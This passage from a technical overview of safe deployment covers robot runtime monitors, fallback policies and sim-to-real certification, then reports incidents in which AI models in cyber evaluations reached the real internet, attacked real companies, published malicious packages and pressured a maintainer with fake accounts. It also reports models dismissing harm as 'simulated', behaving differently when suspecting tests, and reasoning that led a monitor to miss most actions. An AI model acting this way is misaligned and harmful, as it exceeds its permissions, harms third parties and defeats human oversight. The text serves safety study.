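Predicting only a short way ahead from fresh observations reduces this problem, as it does in planning. But comparing predictions with observations can't reveal a danger before it has any effect. When the delivery robot steps on a metal cover that is about to give way, the predicted and observed states match until the cover moves.

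### False alarms and stopping distance

Suppose a monitor makes ten checks per second, and 0.1% of the checks in normal operation raise an alarm. The monitor makes 36,000 checks an hour, so it raises about 36 false alarms an hour. If the robot leaves its competence region once in 100 hours, there will be about 3,600 false alarms for each real one.

One way to reduce false alarms is to require several alarms in a row. If the errors were independent, three consecutive false alarms would start about once in a billion checks, or once in three years of continuous operation. In practice, a strange shadow may affect ten checks in a row, so the benefit is much smaller. The requirement can also make the monitor miss real problems. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a driving test in which a monitor could intervene only after three consecutive warnings. The warning did not last that long, and the car hit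 a pedestrian.

Simple rules can miss many unsafe cases while also flagging many safe ones. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) compared driving monitors and found that a rule based on keeping two seconds behind the vehicle ahead flagged only 4 of 9 unsafe cases but also flagged 33 of 91 safe ones.

The other requirement is time. A robot that moves at speed v, takes t seconds to react and brakes at rate b needs a distance of

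vt + v²/(2b)

to stop. At 2 meters per second, with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 2 meters per second squared, it travels 1 meter before the brakes act and 1 meter while braking. If the alarm comes 1.5 meters from the edge of a loading dock, the robot is still moving at 1.4 meters per second when it goes over.

The robot needs more distance to stop if the alarm is for a slippery floor. On a surface where it can brake only half as hard, the same robot needs 3 meters. A monitor that has just detected unexpected slipping should therefore not rely on the stopping distance engineers measured on dry concrete.

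*Dual Stress* (Chahine, Abanes and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor on a small simulated car driven through 2,000 scenes of crossing traffic. At every step, the car's controller plans a path while trying to keep a set distance from each obstacle, and the monitor raises an alarm when the controller's calculations show that this takes unusually high effort. The simulator included tire slip and steering delay, which the controller's own model left out. An alarm counted as a success only if it came at least 0.1 seconds before the last moment when braking could still prevent a collision.

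In 309 scenes, the car crashed although braking would have helped. The effort alarm came in time in 69% of them, compared with 47% for a set of 15 alarms based on distance, closing speed and similar measures. The team had tuned every alarm to go off in at most 10% of harmless scenes. In 78 crashes, neither approach gave an alarm in time. An alarm always went off in these cases, but the best one typically came 0.05 seconds too late. A test that counted any alarm before the crash could have scored them as successes.

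The team then repeated 85 scenes in which only the effort alarm had gone off in time, and applied full braking when it did. This prevented the crash in 82 of them. The team has not yet checked how many crashes the same braking would have prevented at times without an alarm.

Early warnings can also be uninformative. In simulated drives, *ProbGuard* (2025) warned of a collision up to 38.66 seconds ahead, but the lead time depended heavily on the alarm threshold. A threshold that gives such early warnings may also produce many false ones, because almost any drive through a city involves some risk of a collision in the next 40 seconds.

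### Stop, switch or ask

The simplest response to an alarm is to stop. This is usually safe for a slow wheeled robot in a warehouse, but a car that stops in a fast lane may be hit from behind. An airplane needs forward speed to stay in the air, and a drone that switches off its motors falls, so after an alarm an aircraft needs another controller to fly it until it can land.

A humanoid robot has a similar problem because it has to keep balancing to stand still, so cutting its power makes it fall. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) adds that a very abrupt stop can itself push the robot beyond what its balance controller can correct. A humanoid therefore needs working balance software to stop safely, whereas an industrial arm can stay stopped without any working software.

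In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor to predict whether a stop would succeed. They recorded a real humanoid carrying out a task, then started a simulated copy from each recorded state and triggered its stopping controller. They counted a state as safe if the simulated robot ended up standing without having fallen or hit anything. In recordings from five new runs of the real robot, the monitor correctly identified 94.1% of the unsafe states and 70.0% of the safe ones.

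A monitor trained in simulation is also reliable only under certain conditions. In simulated tests, raising the friction reduced one such monitor's accuracy on unsafe states from 88.8% to 74.7%. With more grip, the robot's feet stopped abruptly and it tipped over them, a kind of fall that had been rare in training. A monitor may therefore become unreliable at the same time as the policy it monitors.

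If a humanoid can no longer stop upright, a controlled fall may do the least harm. In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026) trained one network to predict the probability of a successful stop and another to estimate how close the robot is to falling. The robot tries to stop only if both estimates have been favorable over the last few checks. Otherwise, its motors switch to damping, which softens the fall.

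The stopping policy succeeded in 96.4% of 179,650 simulated trials that began in poses from human motion recordings. It worked in more than 94% of trials below 2 meters per second but became unreliable between 2 and 3 meters per second. The two networks together approved only 3.89% of the stops that would have failed, and 99.78% of the stops they approved succeeded. If these figures describe the same trials, the networks refused roughly a third of the stops that would have worked. Each of those refusals causes an unnecessary deliberate fall, which could damage the robot or injure somebody beside it.

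A machine can switch to a *fallback policy*, a simpler and more trusted controller, instead of stopping immediately. The switch has to happen while the machine is still in a state that the fallback policy can handle. Developers also have to decide when the main policy may take over again. In Cao and Bansal's simulated tests with a robot arm, UNISafe often classified the arm's state as unfamiliar and repeatedly switched to the fallback policy until the arm stalled. Their own filter also left some tasks unfinished, because the main policy had never learned to resume from the positions where the fallback policy left the arm. They consider this acceptable because an unfinished task can be continued later, whereas damage such as a broken vase is permanent.

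The third option is to ask a person. *SAFE* (2025), which predicts failures of robot policies that follow spoken or written instructions, assumes that an alarm will either end the task or bring in a human monitor. A person may recognize a danger that none of the detectors can measure, but needs time to understand the scene. Ten robots that each raise 36 false alarms an hour would also interrupt their supervisor every ten seconds on average. Before asking for help, the machine therefore has to reach a state where it can wait safely, and an aircraft or a humanoid needs a working controller even to do that.

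## Moving from simulation to the real system in tested steps

A runtime monitor can limit damage only once a policy is running on the real machine. Before that, developers must decide whether to run it there at all, and how much it may still learn by trial and error. They can restrict this real-world exploration by moving from simulation to reality in small steps and testing each one first.

### Test tracks and cautious trials

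Car makers test automated cars on closed tracks before using public roads. *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (Hsu, Ren and colleagues, 2022) bases a robot training method on this practice. The robot trains first in widely varied simulations and then in a "lab" of environments that resemble its future workplace. During lab training, a safety filter switches from the task policy to a backup policy when it predicts that the robot would otherwise come too close to an obstacle.

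The filter learns from distances to obstacles, so it can learn from near misses and needs fewer collisions during training. Depending on the setting, the method had 4% to 77% fewer safety violations than earlier methods.

Lab training also produces a certificate. Suppose each run gets a score between 0 and 1, with 0 for any run that includes a violation, and the average over N lab environments is R. With probability at least 1−δ, the expected score in new environments of the same kind is at least

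R − √[(KL + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N]

where KL measures how much lab training changed the robot's behavior. Even if KL is zero, with δ = 0.01 the formula subtracts about 0.20 for 100 environments and 0.07 for 1,000. A robot with a perfect record in 100 rooms would therefore get a certificate for only about 80%.

The method needs so many environments that the team used a simulated lab. They then tested the policy on a four-legged robot in ten real indoor spaces. The certificate assumes that the real rooms resemble the simulated ones, so it doesn't cover part of the sim-to-real gap.

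In *SafeAPT* (Kaushik, Arndt and Kyrki, 2022), a robot chose cautiously among policies prepared in simulation. In one task, an arm had to hit an ice hockey puck so that the puck stopped at a chosen point and stayed at least 10 centimeters from the edge of a table. The simulator supplied a policy for each region of the table and a safety score for each policy, equal to the policy's worst result across different levels of friction.

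On the real arm, a statistical model started from these scores and corrected them after every shot. It gave each policy a predicted safety score μ and an uncertainty σ, and the robot could try a policy only if μ − κσ was at or above the limit. If κ is 2 and the model is accurate, an approved shot has at most a 2.3% chance of falling below the limit.

The real arm never broke the limit in eight runs of up to 15 shots. When the team turned off the corrections and relied on the simulated scores, the arm broke the limit 4.4 times per run on average. Eight runs give at most 120 shots, and even if those shots were independent, seeing no violations would be compatible with a violation rate of 2.5%. The first shot also depends entirely on the simulated scores.

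The most cautious policy does not always perform best. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2025) compared policies trained with different risk settings on a real four-legged robot. One took short steps and failed to climb a ramp in 30% of attempts, while another trotted steadily and did best. The method includes an algorithm that chooses among such policies based on their performance.

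### A fallback policy with a reserved budget

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, a method that lets a real robot try new behavior as long as a cautious fallback policy can still take over in time. SOOPER starts with this fallback policy, which is safe but may be slow. The policy can come from a simulator, and in the simulated tests the team trained it with SPiDR.

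The robot has a safety budget d for each episode. Before every action a, it checks whether

cost so far + γ^t·Q(s, a) < d

Here Q is the predicted cost of taking action a now and leaving the rest of the episode to the fallback policy. The prediction is pessimistic because it includes a penalty wherever the world model is uncertain. If the total is below the budget, the learner acts; otherwise, the fallback policy does.

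Suppose the budget is 10 and the robot has used 6, ignoring discounting. The learner proposes cutting a corner. The model predicts a further cost of 2 and adds 1 for uncertainty, so the total is 9 and the robot may go ahead. Later, the robot has used 7, and the next proposal has a predicted cost of 2, plus 2 for uncertainty. The total is 11, so the fallback policy takes over. The learner can explore using only the part of the budget that the fallback policy would not need to finish safely.

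The learner tries bolder behavior in the world model. An imagined rollout ends where the fallback policy would take over, and the learner receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward that policy would still earn. If the estimate is 40 points and the learner can find its own safe route worth 70, training favors that route. When rollouts continued past this point, the learner got no signal that it was relying on the fallback policy, and its costs stayed high on two simulated tasks.

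The learner also earns a bonus for entering situations where the model is uncertain, whereas MOPO penalizes this. The pessimistic cost check keeps the learner from entering those situations too early. As new recordings reduce the uncertainty, the predicted cost falls and the robot can go further.

### What SOOPER's theorem assumes

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode, including the first. They also prove that the total reward lost compared with the best safe policy grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The proof relies on five conditions:

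- Random disturbances to the machine's motion follow a normal distribution.
- The motion, reward and cost change gradually between neighboring states and actions, at rates with known limits.
- The motion is regular enough for a model to learn it from limited data.
- The fallback policy is safe on the real machine, and its expected cost from any state is no higher than that of the best safe policy.
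- The real outcome always lies within the world model's stated margin of error.

The condition about disturbances seems the least important, because SOOPER stayed within its budget in simulated tests with a different kind of noise. The condition about gradual change does not strictly hold even in the team's own tests, where the cost jumps as soon as the robot touches an obstacle.

The last two conditions matter most for safety. A fallback policy trained in a simulator is safe only if it was trained cautiously enough to allow for the simulator's errors. The practical version of SOOPER estimates its margin of error from disagreement among neural networks, so it can miss errors that all the networks share.

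The team tested SOOPER on a fast remote-controlled car that had to reach a goal behind three tires. The car made 60 decisions per second, with delays in its controls and position measurements. Hitting a tire at high speed counted more against the safety budget than touching it gently. The fallback policy came from a conventional physics simulator. Over five training runs, the car stayed within the budget on average throughout training, and it ended with about twice the fallback policy's reward. SOOPER also stayed within the budget when the fallback policy came from about ten minutes of recorded driving.

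The theorem limits only the expected cost of an episode, and SOOPER needs a reset after each one. Wendl and colleagues list learning without resets and stricter limits on particular states as open problems.

### Testing a new policy on old recordings

SOOPER lets an unproven learner act on the real machine. Dejavu, introduced by Tangri and Calliess in November 2026, instead keeps a new policy off the machine until it passes a test. The machine already runs a safe policy, the *baseline*. Developers use a simulator to train a *candidate* replacement, by SPiDR or any other method, and test it on recordings of the baseline running on the real machine.

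The test uses *importance weighting*. For each recorded action a in state s, a program calculates the ratio

ρ = π_candidate(a|s) / π_baseline(a|s)

For each recorded action, the program divides the probability that the candidate would have chosen it by the probability that the baseline would choose it. It then multiplies these ratios together from the start of the recording up to each step, and multiplies the cost at that step by the result.

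Suppose a robot reaches a fork where the baseline goes left or right with equal probability. Going right incurs a one-point penalty, and going left incurs none. The candidate would go left 80% of the time, so the ratio is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for left and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for right. In 100 recordings, the robot goes right about 50 times, and each of those penalties counts as 0.4 points. The total is about 20 points, or 0.2 per run, which is the candidate's true expected penalty, although the candidate has never controlled the robot. The calculation doesn't need a simulator because the recordings come from the real fork.

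### Why large changes are hard to certify

The products of these ratios can grow quickly. If the ratio is 1.1 at every step, the weight is about 2.6 after 10 steps, 117 after 50 and 13,800 after 100. The weights average 1 over all possible recordings, so when a few are huge, most of the others must be close to zero.

Over 50 forks in a row, a candidate that goes left 80% of the time typically does so 40 times. The baseline goes left at least 40 times in only about one recording in 84,000, and a recording with exactly 40 left turns has a weight of about 15,000. A typical baseline recording, with 25 turns each way, has a weight of about 0.00001. A thousand such recordings would be almost useless for evaluating the candidate. If the candidate went left only 55% of the time, the typical recording would have a weight of 0.78, and the same data would be very useful.

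Dejavu therefore penalizes a candidate during training for differing too much from the baseline. A candidate that passes becomes the new baseline, and its recordings can support the next small change. Over many updates, the policy can become very different from the original.

The method cannot certify an action that the baseline never takes. If the baseline always follows the gravel path across the yard, no number of recordings will show whether the wet grass is safe. The baseline therefore has to vary its actions at random, so some exploration still happens in the real world.

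### A test that developers can check at any time

Because the recordings are a random sample, the program also needs a margin for error. Its test works like a series of bets that the candidate's cost is below the limit. The program starts with an imaginary capital of 1 and multiplies it after each recording by

1 + λ(m − Y)

Here Y is the recording's weighted cost on a scale from 0 to 1, m is the cost limit on the same scale, and λ is the stake, which the program chooses before it sees the recording. If the candidate's true cost is at or above the limit, the bets are at best fair, and the probability that the capital ever reaches 1/α is at most α. For α = 0.05, the candidate passes when the capital reaches 20.

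If m is 0.1 and λ is 0.5, a recording with zero cost multiplies the capital by 1.05, and 62 of these in a row are enough to pass. A recording with the maximum cost multiplies the capital by 0.55, which cancels the gain from about 12 zero-cost recordings.

Developers can check the result after every batch and stop as soon as the candidate passes, because the bound remains valid however often they check. An ordinary test is designed for a fixed number of recordings, so each additional check would give an unsafe candidate another chance to pass by luck.

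### An error budget for all future updates

A machine updated for years will go through many tests. If each has a 1% chance of approving an unsafe policy, the bound on the total chance reaches 100% after 100 tests. Dejavu instead limits the total chance across all future tests, to 7.5% in the experiments, and gives each successive test a smaller share of that total. The shares are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on, which add up to 1. Another 2.5% covers the possibility that the first baseline was unsafe. The probability of ever deploying a policy that exceeds the cost limit is then at most 10%.

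If each test's share of the error budget kept shrinking, the tests would eventually become almost impossible to pass. When a candidate passes, Dejavu therefore carries that test's share over to the next test. This is valid because approving a safe candidate uses none of the allowed error, and approving an unsafe one means the guarantee has already failed. If every candidate passes, the error allowed per test settles at about 4.8% instead of falling to zero. If a candidate fails, Dejavu keeps the recordings and reuses them to test the next one.

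### Results on three benchmarks

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three tasks, with 20 training runs each. In every task, they used a second simulator with different settings in place of the real world. They deliberately made the training simulator too optimistic.

| | Running | Navigation | Icy lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety cost | 1 per step above 3.21 m/s | 1 per step in a hazard zone | 1 per visit to an icy tile |
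| Main difference in the "real" world | Motors 10–30% stronger | Motors 10–30% stronger, commands one step late | Moves succeed 30–40% of the time instead of 50% |
| Limit on expected discounted cost | 5 | 8 | 1.4 |
| "Real" steps used, average | 9.57 million | 8.65 million | 0.80 million |

Dejavu stayed within its error budget on all three tasks and earned more reward than the other safe methods, including SPiDR. A 2015 method that also tests candidates on recordings was safe but hardly improved its policy. A method that learned directly in the "real" world earned the most reward but often exceeded the safety limit.

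The main drawback is the amount of data required. At 20 steps per second, 9.57 million steps would take a real robot about five and a half days of continuous operation. According to the formulas, a test also needs more recordings when the candidate's cost is closer to the limit. In the running task, the first test would need about 430 recordings of 1,000 steps each, even if none contained any cost. A candidate with a cost of 4, one point below the limit, would need more than 2,100 on average, about twice as many as a single test may collect.

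### Does simulator quality really not matter?

Tangri and Calliess write that the quality of the simulator affects only how much real data the method needs, not its safety guarantee. This is true of the test itself, which uses only real recordings and the two policies' action probabilities. A bad simulator tends to produce candidates that are unsafe or only barely safe. The test will probably reject them, in which case the developers have wasted data and the machine keeps its old policy.

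The simulator can still matter before the first test, because Dejavu needs a safe starting policy. In the running and navigation tasks, that policy was trained in the simulator with a much stricter cost limit. To certify it, the team ran it for 256 episodes in the "real" world. On a physical robot, those episodes would be an ordinary first deployment, and their safety would depend on the simulator. This problem does not arise if a trusted controller is already in use, as in many factories and power plants.

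The guarantee also assumes that the importance weights never exceed a known maximum. The experiments capped them at about 2.72. A weight that grows by a factor of 1.1 per step exceeds that cap after 11 steps, and runs in two of the tasks lasted 1,000 steps. Capping a weight can only lower the estimated cost, so it makes an unsafe candidate more likely to pass.

The average weight would have been 1 if the cap had never applied. It was 0.80 in the running task, 0.92 in navigation and 0.98 on the icy lake, so the assumption did not hold exactly in any of them. If the weight lost to the cap fell on situations no more dangerous than the rest, the estimate for the running task was about 20% too low, or one point at the limit of 5. In the worst case, with an average weight of 0.80 at every step, the paper's bound would allow an error of 20 points. The good results suggest that the actual errors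 were small, but experimental evidence does not restore the guarantee.

Developers also may not test a candidate on the same recordings of the current baseline that they used to train or choose it. So if they want to correct the simulator for the next candidate with some of their newest real data, they have to leave that data out of the test.

The certificate also holds only while the environment stays the same. If the brakes wear out or winter comes, old recordings no longer represent what the candidate will encounter, so a certified policy still needs live alarms. Tangri and Calliess leave changing conditions and machines that run without resets to future work.

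Finally, the guarantee limits expected discounted cost, so it does not rule out individual catastrophes and gives little weight to those late in a run. The 10% lifetime chance of deploying a policy that exceeds the limit would also be too high for many dangerous machines. Reducing that chance to 1% would increase the minimum data for the first test by only about 58%, because the data requirement grows with the logarithm of 1/α.

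A very low limit on accidents takes many more runs to certify. Suppose the limit were one wrecked robot in 10,000 runs, without discounting. With the same cap on the weights and the same error level as in the first test, the baseline would have to complete about 216,000 runs without a wreck before a candidate could pass. At one run per minute, that would take five months.

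## Software agents in sandboxes and simulated tools

An agent built on a language model acts by writing commands that other programs carry out. It can email the wrong person, delete the only copy of a file or spend somebody's money. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, give the example of deleting an item on a real website and note that most such environments have no reliable reset. Developers therefore let these agents practice in substitute environments too.

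Suppose an agent has to delete inactive customer accounts from a company's database and notify the owners. Developers can protect the customers from its mistakes in several ways:

- In a *sandbox*, the agent uses real software on a copy of the database, and the sandbox blocks outgoing email.
- With a *simulated tool*, there is no database. A language model reads the command "delete account 41" and writes the reply that a database would give.
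- With *imagined outcomes*, the agent works on the real database, but a language model first predicts what each possible action would do.

A sandbox is a kind of simulator because its behavior follows from written code. A language model that simulates a tool or predicts outcomes is a learned world model.

### Generated programs

Building a sandbox by hand for every service takes a lot of work. *Agent World Model* (2026) automates this with a pipeline that has generated 1,000 environments for everyday situations, each a working program with its own database. If the agent cancels an order, the database keeps the change. At the end, a program can use the database to check whether the agent did the task, without relying on the agent's report.

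Agents trained only in these environments did well on three benchmarks that the environments were not designed for. But the generated services don't copy real ones, so an agent can learn from them that shops have orders and refunds, but not that a particular shop's "archive" button permanently deletes the order.

### A language model that plays the website

In DreamGym, a system from Chen and colleagues, a language model takes the place of a working website. When the agent acts, the model receives the task, the history so far and the most similar steps from a store of past experience. It writes out its reasoning about what the action would do, then produces the next page and a reward. The page is a short text list of things the agent can click on, and the reward is 1 if the agent finishes the task and 0 otherwise.

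DreamGym's model learned from recordings of agents using websites, including public benchmark data. For each recorded step, a language model explained why the action led to the next page, and DreamGym's model learned to produce both the explanation and the page. DreamGym also generates new tasks, favoring variations of tasks that the agent sometimes completes and sometimes fails.

On WebArena, a set of practice websites, agents trained in DreamGym beat every alternative by more than 30%. In another test, agents that started in DreamGym and then continued in the external environment did over 40% better than agents trained there from scratch, while using less than 10% as much external data. Less practice on real websites leaves fewer chances for a harmful mistake, although these figures measure task success, not harm.

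Chen and colleagues argue that training does not need a perfectly realistic environment, only varied and informative experience with sensible consequences for actions. This is plausible for learning to finish tasks, because an agent can adjust when a real page looks different from what it expected. It is less reassuring for deletions and payments, which the agent has to get right the first time.

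*Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) uses one model to simulate the tools and the user and to assign the reward. On OfficeBench, a benchmark of office tasks, agents trained this way outperformed agents trained in the real environment. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* suggests that the simulated feedback was more consistent. However, if the simulating model misinterprets the task, it can generate a wrong outcome and then reward it, which makes model exploitation harder to notice.

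### Imagining an action before taking it

WebDreamer, a 2024 system by Gu and colleagues, simulates the outcomes of possible actions before choosing one on websites where some actions, such as confirming a purchase, can't be undone. A language model proposes several actions and describes how each would change the page. It then rates whether each result would complete the task, make progress toward it or do neither, and the agent takes the highest-rated action.

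On VisualWebArena, another set of practice websites, predicting the outcomes of actions before taking them raised the share of completed tasks from 17.6% to 23.6%. A search that tried the actions on the site and backtracked reached 26.2%, but it works only where the agent can undo everything it tries. Predicting an outcome prevents harm only if the prediction includes the harm. If the model predicts that "remove" will hide an account when the button actually erases it, the agent will go ahead.

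### What simulated services get wrong

*EnvSimBench* (2026) tested seven leading language models as simulators on 400 cases from 167 environments. The models were much less accurate when an action changed something than when it changed nothing. This is a serious weakness for safety training, because most dangerous actions change something.

The benchmark also describes "silent state drift", in which the simulated records stop matching what the agent has done and no error message appears. If a simulator gets 95% of changes right and never corrects a mistake, its records have only a 36% chance of still being correct after 20 changes.

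*EnvScaler* (2026) points out that language models have no dependable way to store the state of the world they are simulating, so it generates programs to do the simulating instead. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) keeps the language model but lists earlier requests and answers in the model's instructions, so that the model can give the same answer when the agent repeats a request.

Predictions also get worse when the agent explores situations the simulator wasn't trained on, as with other learned world models. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, adds that generated web pages can respond in impossible ways or give wrong feedback, and that many artificial tasks are simpler than real ones.

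A sandbox with a real database keeps its records consistent, but it usually doesn't simulate other people. If the agent emails 5,000 customers by mistake, the sandbox may return 5,000 delivery confirmations, but nobody complains or acts on the false message.

### When the sandbox is connected to the real world

Unlike a simulated robot, a software agent can leave its sandbox, because the sandbox is real software on a real computer. One wrong network setting can connect it to other people's computers.

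Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents of this kind involving its Claude models. In each, a model was taking a cybersecurity test in which it had to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of data. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected to the real internet. The models ran without their usual safeguards against cyberattacks, as is standard in such tests.

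Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used one of them to get into a real security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had almost the same name as the test's fictional target. An internal research model broke into an outside system and stopped once it recognized that the system was real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible and tried to end the run, but a fault in the test prevented it from doing so. It later broke into an outside system.

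Anthropic searched about 481 million records of model activity and found no other cases as severe. It also found no sign that the models had tried to hide what they did or pursued any goal besides the assigned task.

OpenAI disclosed a different kind of failure in July 2026, in which several of its models broke out of an isolated test environment, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September.

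### Evidence that the models discounted

In July, Anthropic said that its models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September and now thinks the models' reasoning was biased toward conclusions that let them continue the task.

Anthropic showed other copies of Mythos 5 the same computer output without the rest of the run, and they were much more likely to recognize it as coming from a real system. Anthropic also replayed parts of the run with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model more often acknowledged that it might do harm, but it kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous.

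In one run, Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company and assumed the company was part of the exercise. Anthropic replayed the run with different evidence added and measured how often the model still engaged with the company's website, even if only to read it.

| Added evidence | Still engaged |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 67% |
| A notice on the site that access was not permitted | 23% |
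| A forceful instruction that access was prohibited | 0% |

For this model, telling it what was off limits worked far better than showing it that the target was real.

Anthropic suggests that its models may lean toward concluding that they are in a simulation when they are unsure, because many of their training environments are simulated. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that nothing was real. It once paid with a coworker's card, reasoning that it was in a sandbox anyway. This behavior became rarer as training went on, so Anthropic doubts that the training consistently rewarded it.

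A possible remedy is to make some practice tasks impossible and reward the agent only for stopping. Anthropic left early versions of such tasks out of Mythos 5's final training and now considers that a mistake. A version trained with more of these and similar tasks averaged about 2.8 on a 10-point scale of biased reasoning (lower is better), compared with 4.1 for the released model.

### Agents that suspect a test

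An agent that suspects it is being tested may also behave better than it would in real use. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) warns that a model could act well in a safety test to improve its chances of deployment or avoid retraining. Good behavior in a simulation would then be weaker evidence that the agent will behave well outside it.

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. In 96% of runs of one AISI test, a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

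The possibility of a test almost always came up in the model's reasoning, but the figure does not measure how often the model concluded that it was in a test, or whether it then acted differently. There is also no rate for ordinary use. If the possibility comes up just as often when the model is working for real customers, considering it does not help the model tell tests from real work.

By the rule of three, after 100 independent runs without a failure, we can be 95% confident that a model's failure rate is at most about 3%. In an extreme case, the model might always behave well when it suspects a test, and suspect one in 96 of the 100 runs. Only the other four runs would then be evidence of how it acts when it suspects nothing, and at the same confidence level, its failure rate in that situation could be as high as about 53%.

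Nobody has shown that Mythos 5.2 behaves this way, but there is some evidence that its awareness of tests affects what it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's examination of the model's internal activity. In 43% of audit records, that activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this made the model's behavior better or worse, or by how much.

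In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In all the harmful runs, the model's reasoning correctly treated at least part of the situation as fake. The real rates may be lower, both for this reason and because the program running the test tried to provoke bad behavior.

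Bad conduct is not harmless just because it happens in a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied an incident in AISI's own tests using simulated copies of it. Mythos 5 often attacked people in these simulations, even in situations where it said, if asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The paper found similar results in other companies' models, and it recommends treating such behavior as important evidence of a fault even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

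### Isolation that does not depend on the agent

Developers cannot rely on an agent to judge correctly whether its surroundings are real, or to act safely once it has. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. In all four of Anthropic's tests, the model was told that it had no internet access, but only a working barrier could have blocked that access. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents.

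AISI's own incident had a different cause. Its testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, to match the tools of a real attacker. The model took unauthorized actions in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. It has since tightened control of internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered its test design, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

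Monitors also need some independence from the agent. Anthropic ran the record of the Mythos 5 incident through a monitor, another language model that looks for dangerous behavior. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the agent's actions, because the agent's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

Before the agent enters a sandbox, developers can run a simple program inside it that tries to reach the internet, and cancel the agent's test if the program succeeds. They can also make sure any passwords and payment cards in the sandbox don't work outside it, and that the agent has a working way to give up.

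An agent in real use cannot be fully isolated, because it needs access to real accounts to do its job. The company with the inactive customers can still keep a backup that the agent has no permission to delete, set a low limit on the agent's payment card, and hold the agent's outgoing email for an hour. The backup makes a wrong deletion reversible. The email delay helps only if somebody checks the messages before they go out.
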